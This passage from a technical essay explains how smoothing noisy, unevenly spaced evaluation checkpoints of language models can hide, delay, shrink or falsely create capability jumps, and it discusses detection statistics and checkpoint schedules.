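Without outlier rounds, the straight-line version raises the smoothed scores just before the jump. Before the developer tested checkpoint 8, the smoothed scores at checkpoints 6 and 7 were both about 25. Afterwards they were 28 and 37, as if the ability had begun to grow two checkpoints earlier. Anyone who saw only the finished curve would think the developer had some warning, but it had none.

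The outlier rounds have a worse effect. After the first pass, the residuals at the last three checkpoints are −3.0, −11.7 and +9.1. Cleveland's cut-off is six times the median absolute residual. If that median is about 1 point, the cut-off is about 6 points, and checkpoints 7 and 8 both get zero weight. The next pass estimates checkpoint 8 by extending a line through the earlier scores, which gives about 25. Checkpoint 7 fits this new curve and recovers its weight. Checkpoint 8 is 30 points off the curve, so it gets zero weight in every further round.

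LOWESS is more likely to discard a real jump on a test with little noise, even though low noise should make the jump easier to recognise. The newest score gets zero weight if the median residual is below about 1.5 points. If the median is 2 points, the score keeps 18% of its weight. That is enough to keep the second-pass value at about 46, because no later scores pull the line down and checkpoint 7 has almost no weight left.

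Adding a ninth score of 55 brings the gain back, but as a gradual rise. With the median residual still at 1 point and six scores in each fit, the smoothed values after two outlier rounds are 25, 36, 46 and 55 at checkpoints 6 to 9. The rounds now give zero weight to checkpoints 7 and 8, the scores on either side of the jump, which show how abrupt it was. Using six of nine scores in each fit matches the default span of R's `lowess`.

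The parabola and the Savitzky–Golay filter keep most of the jump at checkpoint 8, but only because they hardly smooth there, removing about 5% of the noise. The exponential moving average lags, showing only 12 points of the 30-point gain at the first measurement after the jump. If later scores stay at 55, it shows 64% of the gain at the second measurement, 78% at the third and 92% at the fifth.

A developer may also refit the curve after every test and watch only its newest value. If the scores stay at 55, the straight-line fit without outlier rounds gives 45.9, 57.5, 59.8, 56.8 and then 55. Greg Stanley and Associates' *Least Squares Filtering and Smoothing, including Savitzky-Golay*, a consultancy's guide for engineers, describes the same overshoot in industrial monitoring. With four scores, its multipliers from newest to oldest are 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. Their running totals, 0.7, 1.1,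 1.2 and 1.0, give the share of a jump that the filter shows after each new score, so it overshoots by up to 20%. According to the guide, this can speed up the detection of problems but can also cause temporary false alarms. With an alert threshold of 58, the six-point fit above would cause a false alarm on the third score. The guide's claim that estimates at the midpoint of a window don't overshoot is true of a straight line but not of a parabola, as the five-point table shows.

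### Why the newest estimate is noisier

At the edge of the data, the fit estimates both the level and the slope from scores on one side only. Gijbels compares the variance of a straight-line fit at the edge with its variance in the interior, using a window of the same width. The variance at the edge is 6.3 times as large with bell-shaped (Gaussian) weights, 7.5 times with parabola-shaped (Epanechnikov) weights, and 8.0 times with equal weights. The fit's standard deviation is therefore about 2.5 to 2.8 times as large at the edge.

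LOESS reduces this penalty by widening its window at the edge. For tricube weights and many evenly spaced points, the variance ratio falls from 7.3 to 3.7, so the noise at the newest point is about 1.9 times the noise in the interior. Schmid and colleagues find noise two to three times higher at the boundary for the filters they compare, including Savitzky–Golay. They also find that Savitzky–Golay can produce strong false ripples when the data end near a peak.

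Widening the window reduces the extra noise, but it also gives the newest score less influence, so a real jump at the end shows up less. Testing the same checkpoint again, with new questions or newly sampled answers, reduces the noise without bringing in scores from before the jump.

### When smoothing does little harm

Smoothing does little harm if the window is much narrower than the flat stretches on both sides of the jump. When LOESS fits a straight line within each window, smoothed scores more than h (half the window's width) from the jump match the true level, apart from noise. The difference between the two levels therefore gives the correct size of the jump. Because the window is symmetrical, the halfway point of the ramp falls at the jump, so the reader can also find when it happened.

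In the 100-checkpoint run, a seven-point window would distort only four smoothed scores, two on each side of the jump. A chart of the whole run would still show an almost vertical rise from 25 to 55. But the largest gain between neighbouring smoothed scores would be 8.6 points instead of 30, so a safety buffer based on it would be far too small.

Short-lived changes need an even narrower window. If a score jumps up and falls back after a stretch as long as h, a straight-line LOESS curve reaches 79% of the jump's height. If the stretch is only h/2, the curve reaches 43%.

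Reducing the number of measurements before smoothing can make this worse. Michoski, Waller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Data Fusion Labeler (dFL)*, a paper on software for fusion-energy data. They used an artificial ten-second signal with a half-second burst of rapid oscillation. When they applied a 31-point Savitzky–Golay filter and then cut the number of samples to a tenth, the burst was weaker but still obvious. In the opposite order, it almost disappeared, because the cut included a filter that removed most of the burst and the 31-point window then covered ten times as much time. A lasting jump would have survived as a ramp, but an ability that appears at a few checkpoints and then fades could vanish in the same way.

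Plotting the raw scores beside the curve is the simplest protection. Cleveland also warns that joining the smoothed values with straight lines can suggest inappropriate values in between, and proposes plotting them as separate symbols during the analysis. Residuals can also reveal a jump. A straight-line fit around an upward jump leaves several negative residuals followed by several positive ones, and jump-preserving smoothers use such misfits to select which side's scores to rely on. The newest checkpoint has only a single score far above the others, so this pattern can't appear there yet. But if the raw scores are plotted, the developer can at least see the score of 55 and test that checkpoint again.

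## How much can noisy and widely spaced checkpoints show?

Noise can hide small jumps in an evaluation curve, and wide gaps between checkpoints can make a fast but gradual rise look like a jump. On a 200-question test, it takes about nine checkpoints on each side of a 5-point jump to see it clearly. Averaging scores reduces the noise, but neither averaging nor smoothing can show what happened between two neighbouring checkpoints.

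### Noise from one checkpoint to the next

Heineman and colleagues measured checkpoint noise in *Signal and Noise* by testing 465 language models, most of them small, on 30 benchmarks. Retraining a large model many times to see how much its scores vary costs too much, so they looked for a cheaper substitute. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters. Ten differed only in their random starting parameters, and the other ten only in the order of the data. Benchmarks with large differences between these runs also had large swings over the last checkpoints of a single run. The R², which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship, was 0.82 for starting parameters, 0.86 for data order, and 0.95 for swings over a whole run. The paper therefore defines noise as the standard deviation of the last *n* checkpoint scores, divided by their mean.

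On ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, the last 30 checkpoints at the 1-billion-parameter scale had scores spanning 1.7 percentage points. The range of 30 independent, normally distributed values averages 4.1 standard deviations, so a 1.7-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The high R² means that benchmarks with noisy endings tend to be noisy throughout, but the noise may still be larger earlier in a run.

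Heineman and colleagues judge how useful a benchmark is by dividing its signal by its noise. Signal is the largest score gap between any two models trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the mean score. At about 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio of signal to noise is almost 40 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. For MBPP, a programming test, it is 0.9, so the standard deviation of one model's scores is larger than the largest gap between models. At 32 billion parameters, the ratio is 8.2 for HellaSwag and 3.6 for MBPP.

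To work out how large a jump within one run must be to stand out, an analyst needs the noise in percentage points, which this ratio doesn't provide. MBPP's relative noise of 0.25 would be 1 point if the mean score were 4%, but 10 points if it were 40%.

Adding questions helps only up to a point. AutoBencher, a test of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, had more checkpoint noise than a 300-question subset of ARC Easy. For some benchmarks, the gains diminished after about 1,000 questions, probably because most of the remaining noise came from fluctuations in the model itself. *Olmo 3* applied the same analysis and replaced its 1,000-question subsets with full tests where possible. It still excluded CruxEval, a test of predicting what code does, from its averages because the results were too noisy.

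Estimating the noise also takes many checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues drew five of 30 checkpoints at random, their noise estimate for ARC Challenge came within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value only 44% of the time. With 20 checkpoints it did so 98% of the time, but this overstates the estimate's accuracy because each draw contained two thirds of the data it was compared with. For independent, normally distributed scores, an estimate from 20 checkpoints falls within 20% of the true value about 78% of the time.

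### What averaging improves

In one of the paper's experiments, Heineman and colleagues tested whether small models can be used to identify the best training data. They took models trained on 25 datasets and checked whether each pair of datasets ranked in the same order at 60 million parameters as at 1 billion. When they ranked the datasets by average score over all 30 tasks, using only the final checkpoints, the order matched for 68.9% of pairs. Averaging the last few checkpoints raised this to 71.3% when done for both model sizes, and to 70.7% when done only for the small models.

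Scores on most individual tasks changed by less than a percentage point. The paper's text reports gains on all except two tasks, but its breakdown for the continuous metric used here shows small drops on five, including SocialIQA, which fell from 79.9% to 79.0%.

Averaging also helped with forecasting, though less consistently. The forecasts used a formula fitted to the scores of small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters. Averaging the small models' last checkpoints reduced the prediction error on 20 of the 30 tasks. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% of the true score, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7% to 8.9%.

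A third experiment, which comes closest to smoothing an evaluation curve, tested whether the ranking of models partway through training matched their ranking at the end. At almost every stage, an exponential moving average of each curve predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint did.

None of these experiments tested whether averaging helps find a jump, and *Signal and Noise* limits its conclusions to ranking and forecasting. A smoother that works well for those purposes can still misdate a jump or make it look smaller. If an exponential average delays every curve by the same number of checkpoints, the order of the models changes little, but jumps appear too late. Suppose model A scores 30 at each of its last five checkpoints, and model B scores 25, 25, 25, 25 and 55. Their averages are 30 and 31, which correctly puts B ahead but makes it look barely better than A, even though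 B now scores 55.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, similarly reports that retesting lowered the peak scores but did not change which version ranked first. Its developers first chose checkpoints using a 36-question test, on which a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about 16 points either way. When they retested on 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck, so a peak on a small test can look like a jump and then shrink on retesting.

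### How large a jump must be to show

Suppose a model's true score is flat, jumps by d points, and is flat again. An analyst averages k scores from before the jump and k from after it. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation s, each average has a variance of s²/k. The variances add when one average is subtracted from the other, so the standard error of the difference is

s × √(2/k).

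If each checkpoint's score has a standard error of s points, a jump of d points can be tested by comparing the average score of k checkpoints before it with the average of k checkpoints after it. For the difference between the averages to reach three standard errors, k must be at least 18s²/d². On a 200-question test with scores near 50%, s is about 3.5 points, so a 5-point jump needs 18 × 12.25/25 = 8.8, or nine checkpoints on each side. With nine, the difference has a standard error of 1.65 points.

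The table gives the number of checkpoints needed on each side for other cases. A noise level of 1.5 points is roughly what a 1,000-question test has, and 0.4 points is the estimate for ARC Challenge above.

| Size of jump | Noise 3.5 points | Noise 1.5 points | Noise 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 221 | 41 | 3 |
| 2 points | 56 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 points | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 points | 9 | 2 | 1 |
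| 10 points | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Large jumps therefore need no smoothing at all to be visible, even on a small test. Averaging matters for jumps of a few points.

The cut-off is three standard errors, rather than the usual 1.96, because an analyst who doesn't know where the jump is must check many places. With 100 possible positions and no real jump, noise could produce at least one difference of at least 1.96 standard errors almost every time. With a cut-off of three, the chance is at most 24%.

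Even so, these numbers are minimums. If the true jump equals three standard errors, noise pushes the measured difference below the cut-off half the time. Detecting the 5-point jump with 90% probability takes 18 checkpoints on each side instead of nine.

The formula also assumes that the score is flat apart from the jump. If the score climbs steadily by 0.5 points per checkpoint, the averages of the nine scores before and the nine after differ by 4.5 points even with no jump. Using more checkpoints reduces the noise but makes this problem worse, as widening a smoothing window does.

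When the two sides have different numbers of scores, k₁ and k₂, the standard error becomes s × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂). If s is 3.5 points, the difference between one new score and the average of nine earlier ones has a standard error of 3.7 points. A jump at the newest checkpoint must therefore be about 11 points to reach three standard errors, and adding more earlier checkpoints cannot lower that threshold below 10.5 points.

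The same formula helps explain an odd result in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*. For each of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, the study looked for the checkpoint where the average score before it differed most from the average score after it. That difference is noisiest near the ends of a run, where one side has few scores, so noise can shift the chosen checkpoint towards the first or last ones. For one kind of contrast, this method placed the main change at step 30,000 of a 30,800-step run, while another method placed it at step 8,200 of the same run.

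### Testing every checkpoint on the same questions

Reusing questions makes the difference between scores before and after the jump less noisy, because subtracting them removes most of their shared error. In Miller's example of random answering, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance. If that part cancels completely, s falls from 3.5 to 2.9 points on a 200-question test. Detecting the 5-point jump then takes six checkpoints on each side instead of nine.

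Comparing answers question by question can reduce the uncertainty further. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and it gets 10 more of the 200 questions right at one checkpoint than at the one before. With separate sets of questions, the standard error of this 5-point gain would be about 5 points. With the same questions, it depends on how many answers changed:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N

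where b questions went from wrong to right, c went from right to wrong, and N is the total. If 20 improved and 10 got worse, the error is 2.7 points. If 12 improved and 2 got worse, it is 1.8 points, and the same gain is 2.7 standard errors.

Conditions other than the questions must also stay the same. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports that testing an unchanged model on a different type of graphics processor could move its loss by up to 0.0045 bits per byte of text. Testing two models in the same session keeps this shift out of the comparison because it affects both. But an evaluation curve is often assembled over several months, and if the hardware, the prompts or the marking program changed between two checkpoints, the curve may jump even though the model did not change. Retesting an older checkpoint under the new conditions would reveal this.

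*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compares two matched runs by subtracting one model's score from the other's at each of six checkpoints. It calls the gain stable only if the mean difference exceeds the standard deviation of the six differences. If the differences are independent, this threshold equals 2.4 standard errors of the mean. In one comparison at 500 million parameters, a gain of 0.8 points on HellaSwag met the threshold because its standard deviation was 0.4. A gain of 3.0 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, did not meet it because its standard deviation was 4.5.

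### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

The scores at two checkpoints show how much the model gained between them, but not whether it gained gradually or suddenly. Any line drawn between the scores, straight or curved, is an assumption. Testing more questions at each checkpoint makes the two scores more accurate but doesn't show what happened between them.

Researchers can examine these gaps with Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved unusually many checkpoints. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each model. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. By their count, the model with the fewest public checkpoints had 30 in the GPT-Neo family, 8 in BLOOM and 2 in OPT.

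Even this schedule leaves wide gaps early on. The model's total training doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but grows by less than 1% between steps 142,000 and 143,000. A change that takes 400 steps would fit inside either interval and look like a jump.

Researchers often test only some of the saved checkpoints. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses 20 of them, doubling the step each time from 1,000 to 128,000 and then adding the final one. That skips all 63 checkpoints between steps 64,000 and 128,000. Biderman and colleagues found a change in that interval. After step 65,000, the accuracy of models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to depend on how often the relevant terms had appeared in the training data. With a doubling schedule, researchers could only tell that the change happened somewhere in the interval,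 which covers 45% of the run.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more runs at each of five sizes and saved checkpoints on the original schedule. To limit costs, they tested 27 of the 154 per run. They found that accuracy improves most after step 1,000, but their next tests come at steps 3,000 and 13,000, so most of the detail of that improvement is missing. They also describe a "sudden shift" towards male words between steps 100 and 1,000. Only four checkpoints fall in that range, at steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000, so "sudden" can't mean anything finer than about a doubling of training. Anyone who wants a closer look at the period after step 1,000 can test the saved checkpoints, but no checkpoints exist between 512 and 1,000.

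A steadier schedule avoids some of these problems. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) let the gap between checkpoints grow in proportion to the step, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end of a million-step run. This takes 222 checkpoints, and after about step 5,000 each gap adds less than 5% to the training so far. They then fit a smooth curve to the model's performance on each word in its context, and count the word as learned when the curve gets halfway from chance to its best value. For a single abrupt change, smoothing usually preserves that halfway point much better than the steepness.

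Uneven spacing can also widen a LOESS window without the analyst noticing. Suppose an analyst plots all the Pythia checkpoints after step 0 on a logarithmic axis and smooths them with a span of 2/3. Each fit uses the nearest 102 checkpoints. Because so many checkpoints come late in training, the window around step 512 reaches to about step 94,000, and a checkpoint at step 11,000 gets half the weight of the checkpoint at step 512. An ability that appeared at step 1,000 would raise the smoothed curve long before that step.

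### Five model sizes

Gaps are usually much wider on the size axis. In a family of five models, each eight times the size of the last, neighbouring models are 0.9 orders of magnitude apart, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A rise narrower than that can fit entirely between two models and look like a step.

The table uses invented, noise-free scores that rise from 25 to 75 around a size of 18 billion parameters, midway between the third and fourth models on a logarithmic axis. Each rise is S-shaped, and its width is the distance from 10% to 90% of the gain. The last two rows use LOESS with local straight-line fits and a span of 1.

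| Parameters, billions | 0.1 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 51 | 410 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Rise over 0.45 orders of magnitude | 25 | 25 | 26 | 74 | 75 |
| Rise over 0.9 orders of magnitude | 25 | 25 | 30 | 70 | 75 |
| LOESS of the sudden step | 20 | 28 | 39 | 60 | 81 |
| LOESS of the 0.9 rise | 21 | 29 | 40 | 60 | 79 |

With 3.5 points of noise, nobody could tell the first two rows apart, and the third would be hard to distinguish from them. The position of the models also matters. If the 0.9 rise were centred on the third model, the middle three scores would be 26, 50 and 74, and the same kind of ability would look gradual. A true step between the third and fourth models can't produce the intermediate score of 50, but noise or a second, smaller step could.

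Pythia's eight model sizes are more closely spaced, with an average gap of 0.3 orders of magnitude and a maximum of 0.4. A rise over 0.9 orders of magnitude would therefore usually include at least one intermediate score, but only if it happened below 12 billion parameters.

LOESS is nearly meaningless with five model scores. At the default span of R's `lowess`, each window holds three of the five scores, and the farthest ones get zero weight. In the middle of the curve that leaves only the centre score, and at each end it leaves two, which a straight line fits exactly. The "smoothed" curve is therefore identical to the raw scores. R's `loess` also uses three scores per window by default, but it fits a parabola, which one or two weighted scores can't determine.

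Raising the span to 1 produces a smooth line, as the table shows. The sudden step becomes a steady climb that starts at 20, below the 25 expected from guessing, and ends at 81, a score no model got. The smoothed versions of the step and the 0.9 rise differ by less than 2 points everywhere, although the raw scores differ by up to 5. Smoothing has therefore removed some of the little evidence about the shape of the rise.

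### Filling the gaps with other models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, make the same point as the DeepMind plan does about five widely spaced measurements, but for research on emergent abilities, where studies of a single model family often have just three to five models.

To solve this, they combined 77 models from 21 families. Compute alone is a poor common axis because some developers get much more ability than others from the same amount. They therefore reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three numbers, which capture about 97% of the variation in scores. The horizontal axis was a weighted sum of the three, with weights chosen for each task. They expressed it as the amount of compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match the model.

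On this axis, Ruan and colleagues found smooth S-curves for four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: two arithmetic tasks, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. Curves fitted to weaker models also predicted the scores of stronger ones well, and much better than curves based on training compute did. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues had to fit the curves using only models below a quarter of their usual compute limit, because many of the models above it were already close to perfect.

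This is good evidence that wide spacing made some rises look more abrupt than they were, but weaker evidence about what happens within a single model family as compute increases. Fitting an S-curve assumes smoothness, and only the closeness of the individual models to the curve can support that assumption. The horizontal axis also comes from test scores. If a small increase in compute suddenly improved a model on every benchmark, the model would move right as well as up, and the curve could still look smooth.

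Earlier checkpoints of a large model can fill the same gaps by standing in, at least roughly, for missing intermediate sizes. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested 147 checkpoints of six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They selected six tasks on which the final models' accuracy stayed low up to a critical size and then rose sharply. Accuracy on the same tasks rose gradually during training. Models of different sizes also tended to score alike when they were equally good at predicting general text.

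Xia and colleagues compare this result with the finding that continuous metrics can turn apparent jumps into gradual gains, but they kept the accuracy metric and added more measurements. Scores on individual tasks fluctuated heavily from one checkpoint to the next, so "gradual" describes the trend through scattered points. For the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, the checkpoints were 4,000 steps apart in a 75,000-step run, or about 5% of training. A single jump as large as the one between the final models should still have stood out, but noise could have hidden several smaller jumps.

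## Can smoothing create a threshold that is not there?

Smoothing can create false thresholds. It can turn noise into plateaus and spurts, add a dip before a real gain, bend the end of a curve upwards, and make one of two identical gains look steeper than the other. Most of these effects can occur with default settings, although the false features are often small. Some published definitions of a threshold also yield a threshold for every curve, even a straight line with noise.

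### Plateaus and spurts made from noise

Neighbouring smoothed scores share most of their data, so their errors are similar. A few scores that are too low by chance become a plateau, and the return to normal becomes a spurt. Statisticians call this the Slutsky–Yule effect. Pollock (2014), in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, recounts that in 1927 Eugen Slutsky applied a moving average to public lottery numbers and got a series that resembled a business cycle. In 1968, another economist found that the long economic cycles Simon Kuznets had reported came from Kuznets's data processing.

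In the invented run below, the true score rises by 1 point per checkpoint. The noise has a standard deviation of about 3 points and is uncorrelated between neighbouring checkpoints. The table omits the measured scores at checkpoints 1, 2, 11 and 12, which are 32, 29, 40 and 44. The smoother is LOESS, fitting local straight lines with a half-width of three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
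|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
| Measured score | 37 | 36 | 36 | 33 | 35 | 34 | 42 | 44 |
| LOESS, line | 34.1 | 35.3 | 35.2 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 37.2 | 39.6 | 41.5 |

The smoothed curve stays at about 35 for four checkpoints, then rises more than 6 points over the next three. The measured scores also rise by 8 points between checkpoints 8 and 9, but they rise by the same amount between checkpoints 2 and 3 and fall by 4 after checkpoint 10. A reader who saw those other swings would be cautious about treating the later rise as a threshold, but the smoothed curve hides them.

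Such patterns are common. With this trend, these settings and independent noise of 3 points, about 10% of the gains between neighbouring smoothed scores are negative, and another 10% are more than twice the true gain. Small gains also cluster, because consecutive gains have a correlation of 0.56.

Pollock accepts calling such waves "spurious", but points out that it is not strictly accurate to say the filter created them. A filter of this kind can only strengthen, weaken or delay fluctuations that the data already contain. The five-point Savitzky–Golay filter does not even strengthen them. It multiplies a regular wave by

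(17 + 24 cos ω − 6 cos 2ω)/35

where ω is the angle the wave advances per checkpoint. This factor is 1 for the slowest waves and falls steadily to −13/35 for the fastest. The slow waves were therefore in the noise all along, and the filter only removed the fast ones that hid them. For an evaluator, however, the waves are still false, because they are in the measured scores and not in the model's ability.

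A wide window makes these waves longer but shallower. Suppose an analyst smooths 100 checkpoints with local straight-line fits and a span of 2/3. In the middle of the axis, noise alone makes the curve change direction about every 27 checkpoints, which could look like stages of training. But if the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the waves have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. They would look like a threshold only on a chart whose vertical axis covers a very small range. A false threshold is more likely with a narrow window or a small test.

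### False alarms from tests on smoothed scores

Testing a smoothed curve for a change is a more serious mistake. The weights (−3, 12, 17, 12, −3)/35 turn independent noise into noise with a correlation between neighbours of

2 × (−3 × 12 + 12 × 17)/(9 + 144 + 289 + 144 + 9) = 336/595 = 0.56.

Suppose an analyst compares the average of the nine smoothed scores before a point with the average of the nine after it, estimating the noise level from the smoothed scores and treating them as independent. Smoothing cuts the estimated noise level by 30% but cuts the real uncertainty of the difference by only 3%, because averaging nine scores removes most of the fast noise anyway. The test therefore gives too many false alarms. The table shows the chance that a flat score with independent, normally distributed noise produces a difference of more than three of the analyst's standard errors at any one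 point.

| Smoother | Correlation between neighbours | Chance of false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3% |
| Savitzky–Golay, five points | 0.56 | 3% |
| Exponential average, β = 0.6 | 0.60 | 7% |
| Moving average, five points | 0.80 | 12% |
| LOESS, line, half-width 3 | 0.85 | 10% |

Visual checks for regular patterns can fail in the same way. *The perils of inferring serial dependence from sample autocorrelations* (McElroy, 2012) includes a simulated series of 50 values, each the sum of four successive random numbers. Values more than three places apart are unrelated, yet their estimated correlations formed smooth waves. Some seemed significant, but none did after McElroy widened the 95% limits from ±0.28 to ±0.46 to allow for the summing.

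The problem can be severe in change detection. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tested a detector built for independent noise on correlated noise. Without an adjustment, the detector could lose its ability to detect changes, so that it "always alarms".

Testing the raw scores avoids the correlation that smoothing adds, but raw scores can be correlated too if a model's fluctuations last for several checkpoints. In *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) subtract from each measurement the part that earlier measurements predict. They use a period without a change to estimate how strongly measurements predict each other. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) shows that a jump makes the scores look more correlated than they are, so an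 analyst who estimates the correlation from the whole curve may overcorrect and miss the jump.

### A false dip before a breakthrough

Fitting parabolas creates a false dip before a jump and a false hump after it, each about 6–9% of the jump's size. This distorts a real threshold rather than inventing one, but it can mislead, for example by making a model appear to get worse at a task just before mastering it.

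More accurate tests make the false dip more convincing. If the score jumps from 25 to 65, the five-point Savitzky–Golay filter produces a dip of 3.4 points. On a 200-question test, that is 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise left after smoothing, so a careful reader might dismiss it. On a 1,000-question test, less noise is left, and the same dip is 3.6 times its standard deviation.

Changing the window size can show that the dip is an artifact of smoothing, because a real decline would stay in the same place. The dip is deepest two checkpoints before the jump with a five-point window, five checkpoints before with an 11-point window, and nine before with a 21-point window.

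Smoothing can overshoot even when the data contain no instant jump. R-bloggers' *Smoothing isn't Always Safe* describes 15,545 noisy measurements that climb steeply and then level off just below −1.26, the highest value in the data. R's default LOESS curve had a hump that lay entirely above that value. Fitting local straight lines made the artefacts smaller but did not remove them, while R's older `lowess` function and a 51-point moving average both gave reasonable curves. Many training curves also rise quickly and then plateau, and on such a curve the hump would look like a peak in ability followed by forgetting. This probably occurs in practice, since it happens at default settings, but it is easy to spot if the data are plotted behind the curve.

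### Upturns at the end of the curve

The last few smoothed scores depend heavily on the last measured one. Suppose the true score stays at 40, and every measurement is exact except the newest, which is 4 points too high. LOESS that fits straight lines to six scores at a time gives 40.4, 41.6 and 42.8 for the last three checkpoints, which looks like the start of a rise. The five-point Savitzky–Golay filter gives 39.7, 41.0 and 43.5, so its curve dips slightly before rising. On a 200-question test, chance alone makes the newest score at least 4 points too high about one time in eight. A false upturn is therefore one of the most likely artefacts for a developer who monitors a model during training.

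Schmid and colleagues tested how smoothing behaves near the ends of noise-free data. They smoothed a bell-shaped peak that was 20 data points wide at half its height, using a Savitzky–Golay filter with fourth-degree polynomials and a 57-point window. In the middle of the data, this lowered the peak by only 10%. They then cut the data off at every distance from the peak. When 49 points remained on one side of the peak, the smoothed curve rippled strongly near the cut, although the data there were almost flat. Most other cuts also caused substantial artefacts unless they were more than about 60 points from the peak. These ripples add to the extra noise that smoothing leaves at the ends.

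They compared three replacements:

- **Savitzky–Golay with tapered weights** reduced the ripples, but strong artefacts remained for some cuts.
- **Whittaker–Henderson smoothing**, which penalises roughness, reduced them substantially.
- **A modified sinc kernel**, a fixed set of multipliers that fades gently to zero, had the weakest artefacts at higher polynomial degrees. It needs data beyond the end, so they first extended the data with a straight line fitted to the last points. Extending the data with a parabola was much worse.

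At the second degree, which corresponds to the parabolas in this section's examples, the last two methods performed about equally well.

Schmid and colleagues used long, evenly spaced series with peaks, while evaluation curves often have fewer than 57 points. But they expect end artefacts with any data that a filter would not reproduce exactly in the middle of a series, which includes jumps. With any of the replacements, the developer still needs later scores to tell whether a high final score is noise or a real gain.

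### Gains that look steeper where tests are closer together

LOESS uses a fixed number of checkpoints in each fit, so its window widens where checkpoints are far apart. Suppose a model's score rises twice during a 20,000-step run. Each rise is a linear gain of 20 points over 2,000 steps, the first centred on step 5,000 and the second on step 15,000. The developer tests the model every 200 steps up to step 10,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. An analyst then smooths the scores using LOESS with straight-line fits to seven scores at a time. The table shows the points gained since the start of each rise, without noise.

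| Steps from the middle of the climb | −2,000 | −1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | +2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| First climb, smoothed | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 19.1 | 20 |
| Second climb, smoothed | 1.0 | 4.6 | 10 | 15.4 | 19.0 |

The smoothed curve rises by the true 10 points per 1,000 steps in the middle of the first climb but by only 5.4 in the middle of the second, so learning seems to have slowed. If the developer reverses the schedule and tests every 200 steps in the second half, the second climb looks almost twice as steep as the first. A reader might conclude that the model had crossed a threshold after which it learned faster, although only the testing schedule had changed.

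The reversed schedule is plausible in safety testing, because a developer might test more often as a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. The smoothed curve would then sharpen where people expect a threshold. A logarithmic axis has the same effect, because checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps get closer together towards the right. A release-date axis also has this effect if developers now release models more often than they used to.

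This artefact can appear even with careful settings, and it is hard to notice because the smoothed curve stays close to the data. The Savitzky–Golay filter requires evenly spaced points, and it also produces the artefact if an analyst applies it to unevenly spaced ones. An analyst can prevent the artefact by setting the window in training steps rather than as a number of points, or by removing the extra checkpoints and smoothing again.

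### Definitions that always find a threshold

Researchers often want a date for a change as well as a picture of it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied how BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, learns grammar. They define a breakthrough as the point of greatest acceleration:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

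where f(t) is the score at step t and Δ is a fixed distance, such as 5,000 steps. The formula subtracts the gain just before t from the gain just after it. Any set of measured scores has a largest value of this kind, so the formula always gives an answer.

If the data are a straight line plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, the line cancels out and leaves noise with a standard deviation of √6 × σ. If σ is 3 points, this is 7.3 points, and the largest of 100 such values is typically about 18 points. An instant gain of 18 points would produce the same value without noise.

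In the invented 12-checkpoint run above, with Δ set to one checkpoint, the formula gives checkpoint 2 for the measured scores and checkpoint 7 for the LOESS curve, where the false spurt begins. The Savitzky–Golay filter can also estimate acceleration directly, with the multipliers (2, −1, −2, −1, 2)/7, and this gives checkpoint 7 too, although the true score never accelerates. Both smoothers give the same result because they use the same noise, so the second result is not independent evidence.

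Chen and colleagues have much better evidence than the formula alone. In each of three BERT training runs with different seeds, attention to grammatically related words rose abruptly at a consistent time, and a break in scores on a grammar test followed. Noise would be unlikely to repeat that timing. The changes also remained when they used continuous metrics or plotted the results against something other than training steps, such as the overall size of the model's weights. When they suppressed the attention pattern during training, the later grammatical ability did not emerge. For the suppressed model, they marked a break in the loss at around step 6,000 but none in attention or grammar, because neither showed a clear one. The formula would have given dates for those two as well, so leaving them out required a separate judgement.

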